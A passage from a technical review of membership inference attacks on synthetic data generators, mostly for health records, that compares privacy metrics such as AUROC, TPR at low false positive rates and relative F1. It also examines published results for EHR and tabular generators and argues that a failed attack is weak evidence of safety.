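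Ranking attacks by accuracy can therefore put them in the wrong order of privacy risk. On the same image collection, one older attack had an accuracy of 53.5% but identified 2.2% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, had an accuracy of 63.8% and identified 8.4% of members at the same FPR. LiRA uses shadow models to estimate the expected loss on each image when that image is in the training data and when it is not.

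The AUROC has the same weakness as accuracy. Half of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers false positive rates above 50%, where the attacker wrongly accuses most non-members. Those rates are no use to anyone who needs the accusations to be right. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the curve on logarithmic axes, which spreads out the corner where both rates are near zero.

These experiments were on classifiers, but Cheng and Bahmani found a similar gap when they attacked the tabDDPM generator with access to the trained model. On shopping records, the AUROC was 0.97, and the attack caught 55.8% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. On credit card records, the AUROC was still high at 0.83, but the attack caught only 0.1% of members at that FPR, the same as guessing, and 5.7% at an FPR of 1%. An attacker could therefore learn something about many card holders but be confident about very few.

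The main problem with TPR at a low FPR is that measuring it reliably requires many held-out records. Cheng and Bahmani held out 10% of 12,330 shopping records, so an FPR of 0.1% allows about one false accusation. The threshold then depends on the one or two held-out records with the highest scores. With 10,000 held-out records, an FPR of 0.1% means ten false accusations, and that count would still vary by about a third by chance. *On Reliability of Efficient Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about evaluations that train many target models, where estimating TPR reliably at a low FPR takes a lot of computation.

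When Jebreel and colleagues retrained the models with different random seeds, the sets of records that the attacker flagged at very low FPRs overlapped little, although the ranking of all records was more stable. The TPR at a low FPR can therefore be a more reliable guide to how many people are exposed than to which people are exposed.

Looking only at the low end would also be a mistake. An insurer that adjusts thousands of premiums could profit from weak evidence about each applicant and might not care about individual mistakes. The credit card result of 0.83 is more relevant to that attacker.

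### When 1% of members stand out

Suppose 1% of members score above every held-out record, and the other 99% have scores with the same distribution as the held-out records. A member from the first group wins every pair, and a member from the second wins half, so:

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$$

At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker identifies all of the first group and 0.1% of the second, so the TPR is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the TPR from guessing.

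How far the attacker can trust an accusation depends on the prevalence $p$, the share of members among the people the attacker considers:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

On a balanced attack set, precision is 0.011/(0.011 + 0.001), or about 92%. But suppose the attacker considers 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. The attacker correctly accuses 11 members and wrongly accuses 99 others, so precision is only 10%. The table shows how the result changes with the threshold:

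| FPR | TPR | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 99% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 67% | 2% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 52% | 1.1% |

A strict enough threshold makes the attacker almost always right, even when members are rare. A real attacker may not be able to find that threshold, because they would need enough reference data to know how high non-members can score.

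Accuracy is no more informative than the AUROC here. Its highest possible value is 0.505, and a median split gives 0.5025. An evaluator with 1,000 members and 1,000 held-out records would attribute either value to chance.

A different attack could have the same AUROC without exposing anyone. If members' scores followed the same bell curve as the held-out scores but were shifted up by 0.018 standard deviations, the AUROC would be 0.505. But the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would be only 0.106%, and precision on a balanced set would be about 51%.

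### Why F1 has no fixed chance value

F1 depends on prevalence through precision. An attacker who calls everyone a member has a TPR of 1 and a precision of $p$, so:

$$F_{\max} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

An attacker who accuses everyone gets an F1 of 0.67 at 50% prevalence and 0.095 at 5%. El Emam and colleagues call this value $F_{\max}$ because it's the highest F1 an attacker can expect without using the synthetic data. An attacker who tosses a fair coin for each person does worse, with an F1 of 0.5 at 50% prevalence. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be worse than accusing everyone at 50% prevalence, but would indicate a very strong attack at 5%.

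El Emam and colleagues propose to measure F1 relative to this baseline:

$$M = \frac{F_1 - F_{\max}}{1 - F_{\max}}$$

$M$ is 0 if the attack does as well as calling everyone a member and 1 if it's perfect. To calculate it, the custodian must choose the prevalence of members that a real attacker would face. Earlier tests had nearly always used 50%. El Emam and colleagues argue that if the training data and the attacker's targets are both random samples from a population of $N$ people, and the training data contain $n$ people, then on average a share $n/N$ of the targets will be members, so the attack set should have the same share.

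They checked this by simulation, using four large datasets as complete populations: the Ontario COVID-19 cases, hospital discharges from Washington state, a Canadian health survey and an international COVID-19 behaviour survey. They drew 5,000, 15,000 or 25,000 records from each and trained two kinds of generator, CTGAN and a method that generates variables one after another using decision trees. They then simulated a real attacker, who drew 1,000 people from the population and classified those who matched a synthetic record as members. They also ran the custodian's version of the test with different shares of members in the attack set. They repeated each simulation 50 times.

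The custodian's F1 agreed with the real attacker's only when the share of members was $n/N$. For example, with 5,000 Washington patients (3.9% of the population) and the tree method, the real attacker's F1 averaged 0.146 and the custodian's estimate was 0.148. When the share was 50%, the estimate could be far too high. The simulation supports setting the share to $n/N$, but it mostly confirms what follows from random sampling and doesn't test whether $M$ detects leakage.

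The F1 scores themselves raise some doubt about that. This table works out $M$ from the real attacker's average F1 for training sets of 25,000 records:

| Population | Share in training | $F_{\max}$ | F1, tree method | $M$, tree method | $M$, CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario COVID-19 | 27.6% | 0.433 | 0.426 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Canadian survey | 19.6% | 0.328 | 0.329 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Washington hospitals | 19.4% | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.19 | −0.13 |
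| COVID-19 behaviour survey | 50% | 0.667 | 0.568 | −0.30 | −0.48 |

The values for the first two populations are almost exactly what an attacker would get by labelling everyone a member. For the Ontario data, this is expected when five of the six fields are allowed to differ. These near-zero values are therefore weak evidence about whether the generators leaked.

The Washington result is more worrying than it looks. At that prevalence, any TPR and FPR that give an F1 of 0.456 also give a membership advantage of at least 0.29, which would mean an accuracy of at least 0.65 on a balanced attack set. Yet the result passes El Emam and colleagues' test, under which any $M$ up to 0.2 is acceptable.

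### What the relative F1 can miss

F1 treats precision and recall symmetrically. Calling everyone a member gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, $p$. An attacker who correctly identifies a share $p$ of the members and calls nobody else a member has a recall of $p$ and a precision of 1, so their F1 is the same and their $M$ is 0. At 50% prevalence, this attacker has identified half of the members with no false positives. At 1% prevalence, an attacker who identifies only the 1% of members who stand out also gets an $M$ of 0.

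Negative values of $M$ need the same care. El Emam and colleagues applied $M$ to synthetic versions of seven cancer trials and got values between −1.42 and 0.052. They take a negative $M$ to mean that using the synthetic data makes an attacker less successful. The −1.42 came from a trial with 773 patients in a population of 1,310, and corresponds to an F1 of about 0.38. An attacker who identified 23% of the patients with complete certainty would get the same $M$. Nothing suggests that this happened, but $M$ alone can't rule it out.

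The correction also doesn't remove the effect of prevalence. An attack with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.1 has an $M$ of 0.22 at 5% prevalence, which fails the test, but −0.125 at 50%, which passes. El Emam and colleagues advise custodians who are unsure of the population size to use a low figure, because this overestimates the risk. A low figure does overestimate F1, but in this example it would lower $M$ and turn a failure into a pass.

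Pilgram and colleagues endorse the general idea of a baseline. In recommendation R5, they write that because F1 depends on prevalence, "it needs to be reported relative to an adversary guessing membership". The panel gave this recommendation a median rating of 5 out of 5, with an interquartile range of 1. They also note that whether precision and recall are weighted equally should depend on the attacker. If false accusations are especially harmful, a measure that gives precision more weight, such as F0.5, would fit better. It would also partly fix the problem with the attacker who identifies half the members without a mistake.

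### The 0.2 cut-off

The panel did not endorse the cut-off. Pilgram and colleagues asked it to rate a relative F1 of 0.2 as an anchor for membership disclosure, and the median answer was 3 out of 5, the neutral midpoint. This statement was the only one of the 11 in the final round that did not become a recommendation. The interquartile range was 1, so the panellists were mostly uncertain rather than divided.

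The history of the number helps to explain their hesitation. El Emam and colleagues took it from Mendelevitch and Lesh, who worked for a company that sells synthetic data. Mendelevitch and Lesh considered a score below 0.2 a "very low risk" but gave no evidence for that level. They also defined the score differently, as (precision − 0.5) × 2 on a balanced attack set, so 0.2 meant a precision of 60%. In their slide presentation *Evaluating Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data Using Membership Disclosure*, Mosquera and Fang describe the same 0.2 as a 20% increase in accuracy.

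These versions can lead to opposite conclusions. If an attacker identifies 58% of members in a balanced attack set with no false positives, $M$ is 0.2, which is just acceptable, but Mendelevitch and Lesh's score is 1, the worst possible.

Later work has nevertheless used the cut-off as an established standard. El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, call 0.2 the acceptable threshold and report values from 0.0035 to 0.080 on three health datasets. The lowest was for 1,420 colon cancer patients in a population of about 1.37 million. With members that rare, an attacker who correctly identified half of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would have an $M$ of about 0.09. Most of the people flagged would not be members, so the low value describes this threat fairly. But it is low mainly because the population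 is so large, and the same attack would have an accuracy of about 0.75 on a balanced set.

The cut-off could also affect which generator a custodian builds. The 2022 paper suggests a formula for tuning generators that gives full credit for usefulness when $M$ is at most 0.2, then gradually reduces the credit as $M$ rises. Even at an $M$ of 1, a generator keeps 81% of the credit. A completely leaky generator with a usefulness of 0.9 would therefore score 0.73 and beat a generator with a usefulness of 0.7 and an $M$ of 0.2, which would score 0.7. For the cut-off to protect people, the custodian would have to reject every generator above it.

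No one can convert 0.2 into an AUROC limit either, because $M$ depends on the threshold and the prevalence, while the AUROC depends on neither. Pilgram and colleagues considered thresholds for attribute disclosure based on general experience with measures such as the AUROC, but dropped them because the evidence wasn't about privacy. The same objection applies to a rule such as "release if the AUROC is below 0.6". People who build diagnostic tests may regard 0.6 as poor performance, but that standard doesn't measure how many patients an attacker could identify.

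Pilgram and colleagues think that release decisions need some threshold, and that it should depend on how sensitive the data are, what harm could follow, and what patients were told and agreed to. A custodian could apply this by limiting the number of patients exposed. With 10,000 patients in the training data, for example, the limit might be that an attacker should not be able to identify more than five of them with a precision above 50% at the real prevalence. If 1% of those patients stood out as in the example above, 100 would be exposed, even though the AUROC of 0.505 would pass any plausible cut-off.

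## What has been measured on health data generators

Most published attacks on synthetic health records have done little better than guessing, though attacks on a few generators have done clearly better. The attacks differ in nearly every step, from how they represent a patient to where they set the threshold, so two results near 0.5 can come from very different evidence.

### Four generators of patient histories

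Stibbe and colleagues compared the published tests of four generators: PromptEHR, HALO, CEHR-GPT and RawMed. All four predict each part of a patient's history from the earlier parts. The only privacy test all four share is a membership attack.

| Generator | How the attack represents a patient | Attack score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEHR | Visits in order, reduced to one number by a shadow model | Output of a small neural network | None needed | AUROC 0.505 |
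| HALO | One set of codes per visit, in order, plus disease labels | Minus the number of differences from the nearest synthetic history | Median split | Accuracy 0.501 (outpatients), 0.492 (inpatients) |
| CEHR-GPT | One list of age, sex, race and codes, without order or repeats | Minus the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest synthetic patient | Distance below 5 | Accuracy 0.4997 |
| RawMed | Table rows written out as text, in a grid of fixed size | Minus the number of grid positions that differ | Not reported | Accuracy 0.498 (MIMIC-IV), 0.497 (eICU) |

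(eICU is a database of intensive care stays from many US hospitals.)

In Wang and Sun's attack on PromptEHR, a small classifier scores each patient by their perplexity, which is higher when the shadow model predicts their visits less well. According to Stibbe and colleagues, the classifier is trained to separate synthetic histories from held-out ones, but is tested on separating training patients from held-out ones. The attack uses synthetic histories in place of members because a real attacker has no labelled members. They are an imperfect substitute because the shadow model was trained on them and should predict them better than it predicts any real patient's history.

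This mismatch probably had little effect on the AUROC. The classifier receives only the perplexity, so if its output rises as perplexity falls, the patients stay in the order their perplexities gave them. With only that one number per patient, it could also hardly memorise individual held-out patients, even if the same ones appeared in both steps.

HALO's attack has a different weakness in that its distances tend to be larger for patients with longer histories. It compares histories visit by visit and ignores any synthetic visits beyond the length of the real patient's history. A patient with a single visit and two common codes will almost certainly have a close synthetic match. A patient with 20 visits of ten codes each would be about 20 differences away even from a synthetic history that reproduced 90% of their codes. A median split on this distance therefore mostly separates short histories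 from long ones. Members and held-out patients should have similar mixes of short and long histories, so the attack's accuracy could stay near 0.5 even if the generator had partly copied some of the long ones.

The fixed threshold for CEHR-GPT also favours short histories, because a patient with many codes will rarely be within a distance of 5 of anyone. Mismatches in sex and race alone add 4. Only 7% of records fell inside the threshold and were labelled as members, which limits accuracy on a balanced attack set to 0.57 even if all those labels are correct. This limit didn't hide a successful attack, because the measured accuracy of 0.4997 means that only about 49.8% of the records labelled as members were members, which is no better than guessing.

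RawMed's result is the hardest to interpret. The grid for a MIMIC-IV stay has 243 rows of 128 tokens, and a wrong digit in a lab value may count as much as a different drug. One extra event can also keep the attacker from recognizing a near-copy, as one extra visit can in a visit-by-visit comparison. Without the threshold, readers can't tell whether the accuracy is close to 0.5 simply because the attacker classified nearly everyone or nearly no one as a member.

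These numbers can't be used to rank the four generators. HALO has the lowest, 0.492, and PromptEHR the highest, 0.505, but HALO's is an accuracy at one threshold, PromptEHR's is an AUROC, and they come from different attacks. The gap between 0.492 and 0.5 would reach two standard errors only with about 7,800 members and 7,800 non-members. A fair ranking would require training the generators on the same patients and running the same attacks on each.

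### One set of attacks on several generators

*Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* makes such a comparison for HALO and three other generators: GHOSTS (a GAN), KoVAE (which compresses and rebuilds records, like TVAE) and Diffusion-TS (a diffusion model). The training data were intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, each with nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood sodium, taken every ten minutes for 48 hours. The researchers split the data by patient, trained the generators on between 25 and 21,057 stays, and generated 20,000 synthetic stays each time. The attack sets contained equal numbers of members and held-out stays.

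Some of the attacks used only the synthetic data. They were the Monte Carlo score, several versions of the distance to the nearest synthetic stay, and a kernel density. Four others also used reference data:

- the distance to the nearest synthetic stay, calibrated by the distance to the nearest reference stay
- DOMIAS with a kernel density
- DOMIAS with a neural network density
- a classifier trained to tell synthetic stays from reference stays

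For most of the attacks, the researchers first compressed the 2,592 values in each stay into 40 summary variables.

The table gives the AUROC of the Monte Carlo attack at different training sizes. The last column gives the standard error for an attacker who guesses, calculated with the formula given earlier.

| Stays in training | Diffusion-TS | KoVAE | HALO | GHOSTS | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
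| 25 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.082 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.041 |
| 250 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.026 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| 21,057 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

Diffusion-TS leaked completely with up to 100 training stays, and at those sizes its synthetic stays were much closer to the training stays than to the held-out ones. KoVAE leaked noticeably with 25 training stays. The AUROCs for HALO and GHOSTS with 25 training stays are less than two standard errors above 0.5, so this attack alone doesn't show that either leaked. Attacks on the patients' fixed attributes, such as age and sex, followed a similar pattern for HALO and GHOSTS, the only generators that produce these attributes.

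According to the study, every attack fails once a generator has more than 500 training stays, and such synthetic data can count as anonymous under reasonable and verifiable conditions. The first claim is nearly right, but at 8,000 stays the kernel density attack on HALO had an AUROC of 0.52, about four standard errors above 0.5 if each stay came from a different patient. Some patients had more than one stay, and this is one of the highest results among many tests, so the evidence is weaker than four standard errors would normally be. Even if the effect is real, it is very small on average.

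### Which of these attacks could have found a copy

The researchers also tested the attacks themselves by giving each one the real training stays in place of the synthetic ones, as if the generator had copied its entire training set. A working attack should then have an AUROC close to 1. The nearest-distance attack scored at least 0.97 with 250 or more stays, and the Monte Carlo attack at least 0.95. But DOMIAS with the neural network density stayed at about 0.50 for every size above 25 stays, as did the classifier with 250 or more. The AUROC of the calibrated distance attack fell from 0.93 at 100 stays to 0.53 at 21,057.

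The cause seems to be tied scores rather than a lack of information. In many of the failed runs, the attacker used the median score as the threshold and labelled nobody a member. At least half of the stays must therefore have shared the highest score. The calibrated distance passes through a function that levels off at 1, so large values may all have rounded to the same number. A custodian can detect such ties by counting the distinct scores before interpreting an AUROC of 0.5.

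A second check gave the attacks only 80% of the training stays. The nearest-distance attack had an AUROC of 0.90, as it should: it recognises the 80% of members that have exact copies and guesses about the other 20%, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5. With 21,057 stays, the four attacks with reference data did far worse:

| Attack with reference data | AUROC when 80% of members have exact copies |
|---|---|
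| DOMIAS, kernel density | 0.59 |
| DOMIAS, neural network density | 0.55 |
| Calibrated distance | 0.53 |
| Classifier | 0.50 |

These attacks barely detected a release made up entirely of real patients' records, so their failure against the generators at this size is weak evidence of safety. Most of the evidence at large training sizes comes from the attacks without reference data, which can find copies but can't correct for how common or rare a patient is.

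### Reference data from other hospitals

In another experiment, the attackers used 8,348 eICU stays as reference data against the generators trained on MIMIC-IV. The members and held-out stays still came from MIMIC-IV. The attacks did about as well as with reference data from MIMIC-IV. The time series study concludes that an attacker doesn't need data from the target hospital, because patients in different US hospitals have similar physiology.

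That conclusion agrees with the DOMIAS experiments, in which rough knowledge of the population was enough. But this experiment is a weak test of it. The attacks with reference data succeeded mainly against generators with very small training sets, and the clearest case was Diffusion-TS. The Monte Carlo attack had an AUROC of 1 against Diffusion-TS without reference data, so good reference data could not raise it. A better test would use a generator that leaks moderately, where the attacker needs to know which patients are rare.

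### How far the 500-stay limit extends

The researchers warn that the limit of 500 comes from a single dataset and may shift with more complex records, and that better attacks will probably narrow the safety margin. The limit may also depend on how long the generators trained. The researchers used each generator's original settings at every training-set size. If those settings fix the number of training steps, a generator trained on 25 stays processed each one about 840 times as often as a generator trained on 21,057. In that case, a hospital that trained for longer on 1,000 stays might see more memorisation than the table suggests.

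Results on other generators also show that a large training set doesn't prevent membership inference on its own. The Bayesian network for Texas hospital data was trained on far more records and was still easy to attack, although memorisation may not have been the cause. The next generator was trained on almost 200,000 hospital visits, and a simple distance attack still found a signal of membership.

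### When each synthetic record starts from a real one

*Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* presents EHRDiB, a generator that bases each synthetic visit on a real one from the training data. It keeps the real visit's main diagnosis and a random share of its other recorded details, converts them into a compressed representation, adds noise, and generates a complete visit from the result. Only the main diagnosis is certain to carry over, but the other retained details influence the output.

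The attack scored each patient by the distance from one of their visits to the nearest synthetic visit, using up to 5,000 members and 5,000 held-out patients. On MIMIC-IV, its AUROC against EHRDiB was 0.534 or 0.539, depending on how EHRDiB turned its predicted probabilities into codes. Against the eight comparison generators, it was between 0.4995 and 0.508. With 5,000 patients in each group, the AUROC of an attacker who guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.006, so the EHRDiB results are roughly six or seven standard errors above 0.5, while those for all eight comparison generators are within two.

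On visits from Duke Health, a US hospital system, the membership inference AUROC was between 0.511 and 0.516 for EHRDiB. For the comparison generators it ranged from 0.492 to 0.505, which is again compatible with guessing.

The amount of real information EHRDiB received clearly affected the attack's AUROC. The researchers trained the model on MIMIC-IV with twelve different ranges for the share of details it received, drawing each visit's share at random from the range. The AUROC was 0.516 when the average share was 20% and 0.598 when it was 50%.

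The width of the range mattered too. The table compares the narrowest and widest ranges with the same average:

| Average share | Narrower range | AUROC | Wider range | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20–40% | 0.527 | 10–50% | 0.534 |
| 35% | 20–50% | 0.543 | 10–60% | 0.547 |
| 40% | 30–50% | 0.558 | 10–70% | 0.569 |
| 45% | 30–60% | 0.574 | 20–70% | 0.581 |

The wider range has the higher AUROC in every row. Each difference is small, but together they suggest that the risk rises faster as the share grows. The visits that supply 60% or 70% of their details therefore probably account for much of the signal. If so, a custodian could reduce the risk by capping the share for any one visit, even without lowering the average share.

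Supplying more details didn't reliably make the data more useful. The researchers trained classifiers on the synthetic data to recognise ten diagnoses and measured how far their average precision fell short of that of classifiers trained on real visits. When 20–50% of the details were supplied, the shortfall was 0.033 and the attack's AUROC was 0.543. Raising the shares to 30–70% increased the shortfall to 0.043 and the AUROC to 0.598. Even with the smallest shares, EHRDiB's shortfall was 0.063, compared with 0.084 for the best of the other generators.

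EHRDiB received details from individual patients and the other generators didn't, so its higher AUROC can't be attributed to its type of neural network. Its AUROC rose steadily with the share of real details, which suggests that those details are the main cause.

Zhang, Yan and Malin found a similar contrast in 2022, using data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and the US research programme All of Us. In partially synthetic data, where the custodian replaces only some fields of each real record, their attack identified members at a very high rate. Fully synthetic data was only slightly vulnerable, and they judged it sufficiently protected in most cases. EHRDiB falls between the two, because it generates new values for nearly every field but still bases each synthetic visit on a particular patient.

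Research on synthetic genomes from the same period was less reassuring about fully synthetic data. Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro tested six generators in *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data* (2022) and found that none combined high usefulness with strong privacy on every dataset. The results depended on the size and type of the training data. Even when the synthetic genomes matched the real population well, some individuals were often still vulnerable. An attacker can combine many small clues from a long genetic record, as Homer and colleagues had shown with pooled DNA.

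### A privacy constraint that did not lower the AUROC

A generator designed for privacy can also do worse on this test than an ordinary one. In *PSyGenTAB*, Ilaty, Shirazi and colleagues (2026) added a privacy constraint to REaLTabFormer, a neural network that generates a table row one value at a time. They defined a privacy score from 0 to 1 that rises with distance from real records and falls with duplicates. The method aims to make the data as useful as possible while keeping this score above a minimum of 0.8. They left the trained generator unchanged and adjusted only how randomly it chose each value.

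Ilaty and colleagues ran three attacks using a diabetes survey with 253,680 records and averaged the AUROCs. The average was 0.56 with the constraint and 0.51 without it. This suggests that the constraint weakens privacy, since 0.56 is further above 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. Ilaty and colleagues instead take the result as confirmation that the constraint doesn't weaken privacy and may slightly strengthen it. The average also understates the difference, because a real attacker would use the best attack available. The strongest of the three had an AUROC of 0.60 with the constraint and 0.52 without it.

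The constraint didn't consistently lower AUROC on the other datasets either. Across all eleven, the average AUROC was higher with the constraint on five, lower on two and the same on four. The largest increase was from 0.76 to 0.89, on a breast cancer dataset with 569 patients. On US census data, the strongest attack's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.74, which Ilaty and colleagues acknowledge may be a drawback of more faithful data.

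One likely reason is that the generator rarely met the constraint. The privacy score on the diabetes data was 0.54 with the constraint and 0.55 without it. Only one of the eleven datasets reached 0.8, and its score was the same without the constraint.

In addition, the privacy score measures how far synthetic records are from real ones, while a membership attack depends on whether they are closer to the training records than to comparable held-out records. Suppose the typical distance from a real record to the nearest synthetic one is 2 for members and 3 for held-out patients. If a constraint raises these distances to 4 and 6, the privacy score improves, but members are still closer and the attack may work just as well.

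Some of the attack results need checking. On a dataset of bank customers, all three attacks had an AUROC of 1.00 with and without the constraint, yet the synthetic data resembled the real data poorly, with quality scores of 0.47 and 0.52 out of 1. Perfect separation by all three attacks more likely reflects a systematic difference between the members and the non-members than memorisation, although a generator can memorise some records and still produce poor data overall. A blind attack on the same two groups would test this explanation. The diabetes results don't have this warning sign, but they come without standard errors, so the size of the increase from 0.51 to 0.56 is uncertain.

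## Whether a failed attack shows a safe generator

When an attack on a synthetic dataset fails, a custodian may want to conclude that the generator is safe. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The attack had an AUROC of about 0.5.
2. No attacker could do better than this attack.
3. Therefore the synthetic data reveal nothing about who was in the training data.

The test provides evidence for the AUROC but usually none for the claim that no attacker could do better, and the conclusion depends on that claim. A real attacker can always copy the custodian's attack, so the best possible attacker does at least as well. They might do much better with a better score, more reference data or more computing time. Apart from sampling error, a measured AUROC is therefore a lower limit:

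$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{best attacker}} \ge \text{AUROC}_{\text{attack tested}}$$

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. On a fair attack set, an AUROC of 0.80 shows that the generator leaks, however badly other attacks do. An AUROC of 0.50 doesn't raise the lower limit on leakage, because anyone can get 0.50 by guessing. This result is evidence of safety only if the attack would probably have found a leak had there been one.

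In their blog post *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines also say that a low score may come from a safe generator or from a poor measurement. They found an attack that worked for every combination of dataset and generator they tried, often where open-source privacy tools on default settings had rated the generator safe. The post gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about how large the leaks were.

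### Synthetic data that pass a distance check

*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a popular kind of test based on distance to closest record (DCR). The evaluator measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record and finds the 5th percentile of these distances, then does the same for held-out real records. The synthetic data pass if their 5th percentile is at least as large, meaning that they are no closer to the training data than the held-out records are. A stricter version adds two more checks, one of which counts exact copies.

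Yao and colleagues used three datasets (US census records, UK census records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data) and three generators (CTGAN, a Bayesian network called BayNet, and IndHist, which draws each column independently). For each of the nine combinations, they picked the 100 records that looked most exposed and ran a separate shadow-model attack on each. They trained 1,000 shadow models per target record, then tested the attack on further generators, half of which had the target in their training data.

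In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed even the strict check. The attacks still reached an AUROC of at least 0.6 for a large share of the targets in most combinations, and at least 0.8 for some. The check flagged 12% of the datasets that BayNet produced from the UK census, but the attacks worked just as well on the other 88%.

Since these targets were outliers, the team also attacked all 1,000 training records for BayNet on the US census data. These synthetic datasets had all passed, yet the AUROC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200. Each value comes from hundreds of generators, so chance can't explain the result.

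The most exposed record shows how a distance check can miss an obvious leak. It belonged to the only person in the US census data whose native country was the Netherlands. That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when CTGAN trained on this record, and in none when it trained without it. But a distance check gives every column equal weight. The synthetic people from the Netherlands often differed from the real one in other columns, and they weren't the synthetic records closest to the target. A hospital's only patient with a rare diagnosis code could be exposed in the same way.

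The shadow-model attack had an AUROC of 0.94 on this record. An attacker who only checked whether the country appeared would have a TPR of 0.92 and an FPR of 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. So even an attack that requires training shadow models can do slightly worse than a search of one column.

In recommendation R3, the consensus panel also discourages using these similarity checks as a stand-alone measure of privacy (median rating 4 out of 5, interquartile range 1). Pilgram and colleagues mostly give reasons why closeness can be a false alarm. For example, a synthetic record may match a patient on age and postcode but have a different diagnosis. Yao's team found that information can also leak when synthetic records are not close to real ones. Given both problems, the distance check has little use beyond catching wholesale copying.

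Yao and her co-authors recommend membership attacks instead of distance checks, including to support claims that a dataset is legally anonymous. The attacks are clearly better at finding leaks, but a failed attack can't establish anonymity, for the same reason that a passed distance check can't.

### Different attacks on the same generator

If a failed attack usually meant that no attacker could do better, different attacks on the same generator would give similar results. The MIDST competition allows a direct comparison of attacks on diffusion models. In *MIA-EPT*, German, Samira and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the synthetic data to predict each column of a record from its other columns. These predictions should be more accurate for records the generator has memorised. They used 25 generators with known training data to learn what members' prediction errors look like, then tested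 the attack on five others.

Against TabDDPM, this attack had an AUROC of 0.562, while an attack by Wu and colleagues reached 0.630. Against ClavaDDPM, a diffusion model for linked tables, the AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.618 respectively. German and colleagues reported the configuration that did best on the test generators, which could have inflated their results. The organisers' blind test suggests that the effect was small: at an FPR of 10%, the attack caught 20.0% of members in that test and 22.0% in the team's own.

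Yao's group used Wu's method on 20 diffusion models whose synthetic datasets had all passed the distance check. On most of the datasets, the attack identified more than 5% of members with no false positives, without access to the trained model. Each test had 200 members and 200 non-members, so on those datasets the attack ranked more than ten members above every non-member, while random guessing would average about one.

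Ward and colleagues tested Gen-LRA in a much broader comparison of nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets, made by nine generators from 35 public tables. Gen-LRA had the highest AUROC in 38.6% of runs, and the next most successful attack, a classifier, did in 16.0%. A custodian who chose Gen-LRA in advance would therefore have missed the strongest attack in about 60% of runs.

The choice of attack mattered even where the leaks were largest. In the 100 runs with the highest AUROCs, the averages were:

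| Attack | Mean AUROC in the top 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Gen-LRA | 0.589 |
| Distance to the nearest synthetic record | 0.579 |
| DOMIAS | 0.546 |
| Data Plagiarism Index | 0.526 |
| LOGAN (a GAN's discriminator) | 0.493 |

A custodian who had run only LOGAN would have seen no sign of a problem. Some of the highest results will be high by chance, especially as several of the tables have fewer than 1,000 rows and so fewer than 100 held-out records. But chance can't explain the whole pattern, because 42 of the 100 runs came from REaLTabFormer, and chance alone would give one of nine generators about 11.

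The strongest attack also depends on the benchmark. In Ward and colleagues' comparison of 57 datasets, the Data Plagiarism Index scored highest more often than any other attack, in 16.2% of runs. In the Gen-LRA benchmark, it scored highest in 10.7%, behind four other attacks. A custodian therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a single attack. Running several is safer if the evaluator corrects for picking the highest result.

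Very little of this evidence comes from patients. Yao's data come from censuses and bank records, and German and colleagues don't name the data used in the competition. Two of Gen-LRA's 35 tables clearly contain diagnoses, one of diabetes and one of thyroid disease, and a few others relate to health, such as one on blood donors. The results show that one attack can fail where another succeeds, which follows from how the attacks work and should hold for patient records too. They don't show how often this happens with health data generators.

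### Which attackers count

Ward et al. argue that a release should be judged by how much an attacker could learn from the released file and plausible reference data, rather than by the strongest conceivable attack. Shadow models require the attacker to know which kind of generator the custodian used, and the custodian can keep that secret.

This means a custodian has to show only that no attacker with the same information could do better, rather than no attacker at all. But the same benchmark shows that this narrower claim is doubtful too, since all nine attacks used only synthetic and reference data and none was best throughout. Ward and colleagues call it an open question whether a best attack of this kind exists. The type of generator may also be hard to keep secret. Only a few types are in common use, so an attacker could try each in turn, and hospitals often publish their methods.

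### ReMIA as a cheaper test

Custodians often skip shadow models because of the cost. Scassola and colleagues designed ReMIA to need only two training runs, compared with 1,200 for their shadow-model attack on a single record. It works as follows:

1. The custodian splits the real records at random into two halves.
2. They train the same kind of generator on each half and draw a synthetic dataset from each.
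3. They train a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart.
4. They apply the classifier to the real records and measure how well its scores separate the two halves.

If the generators learned only general patterns, the synthetic datasets differ only by chance and the classifier can't tell which half a real record came from, so the AUROC is about 0.5. If each generator memorised some of its own half, the classifier picks up traces of those records. Because the traces may be faint, the custodian trains the classifier until it separates the two sets of synthetic records almost perfectly.

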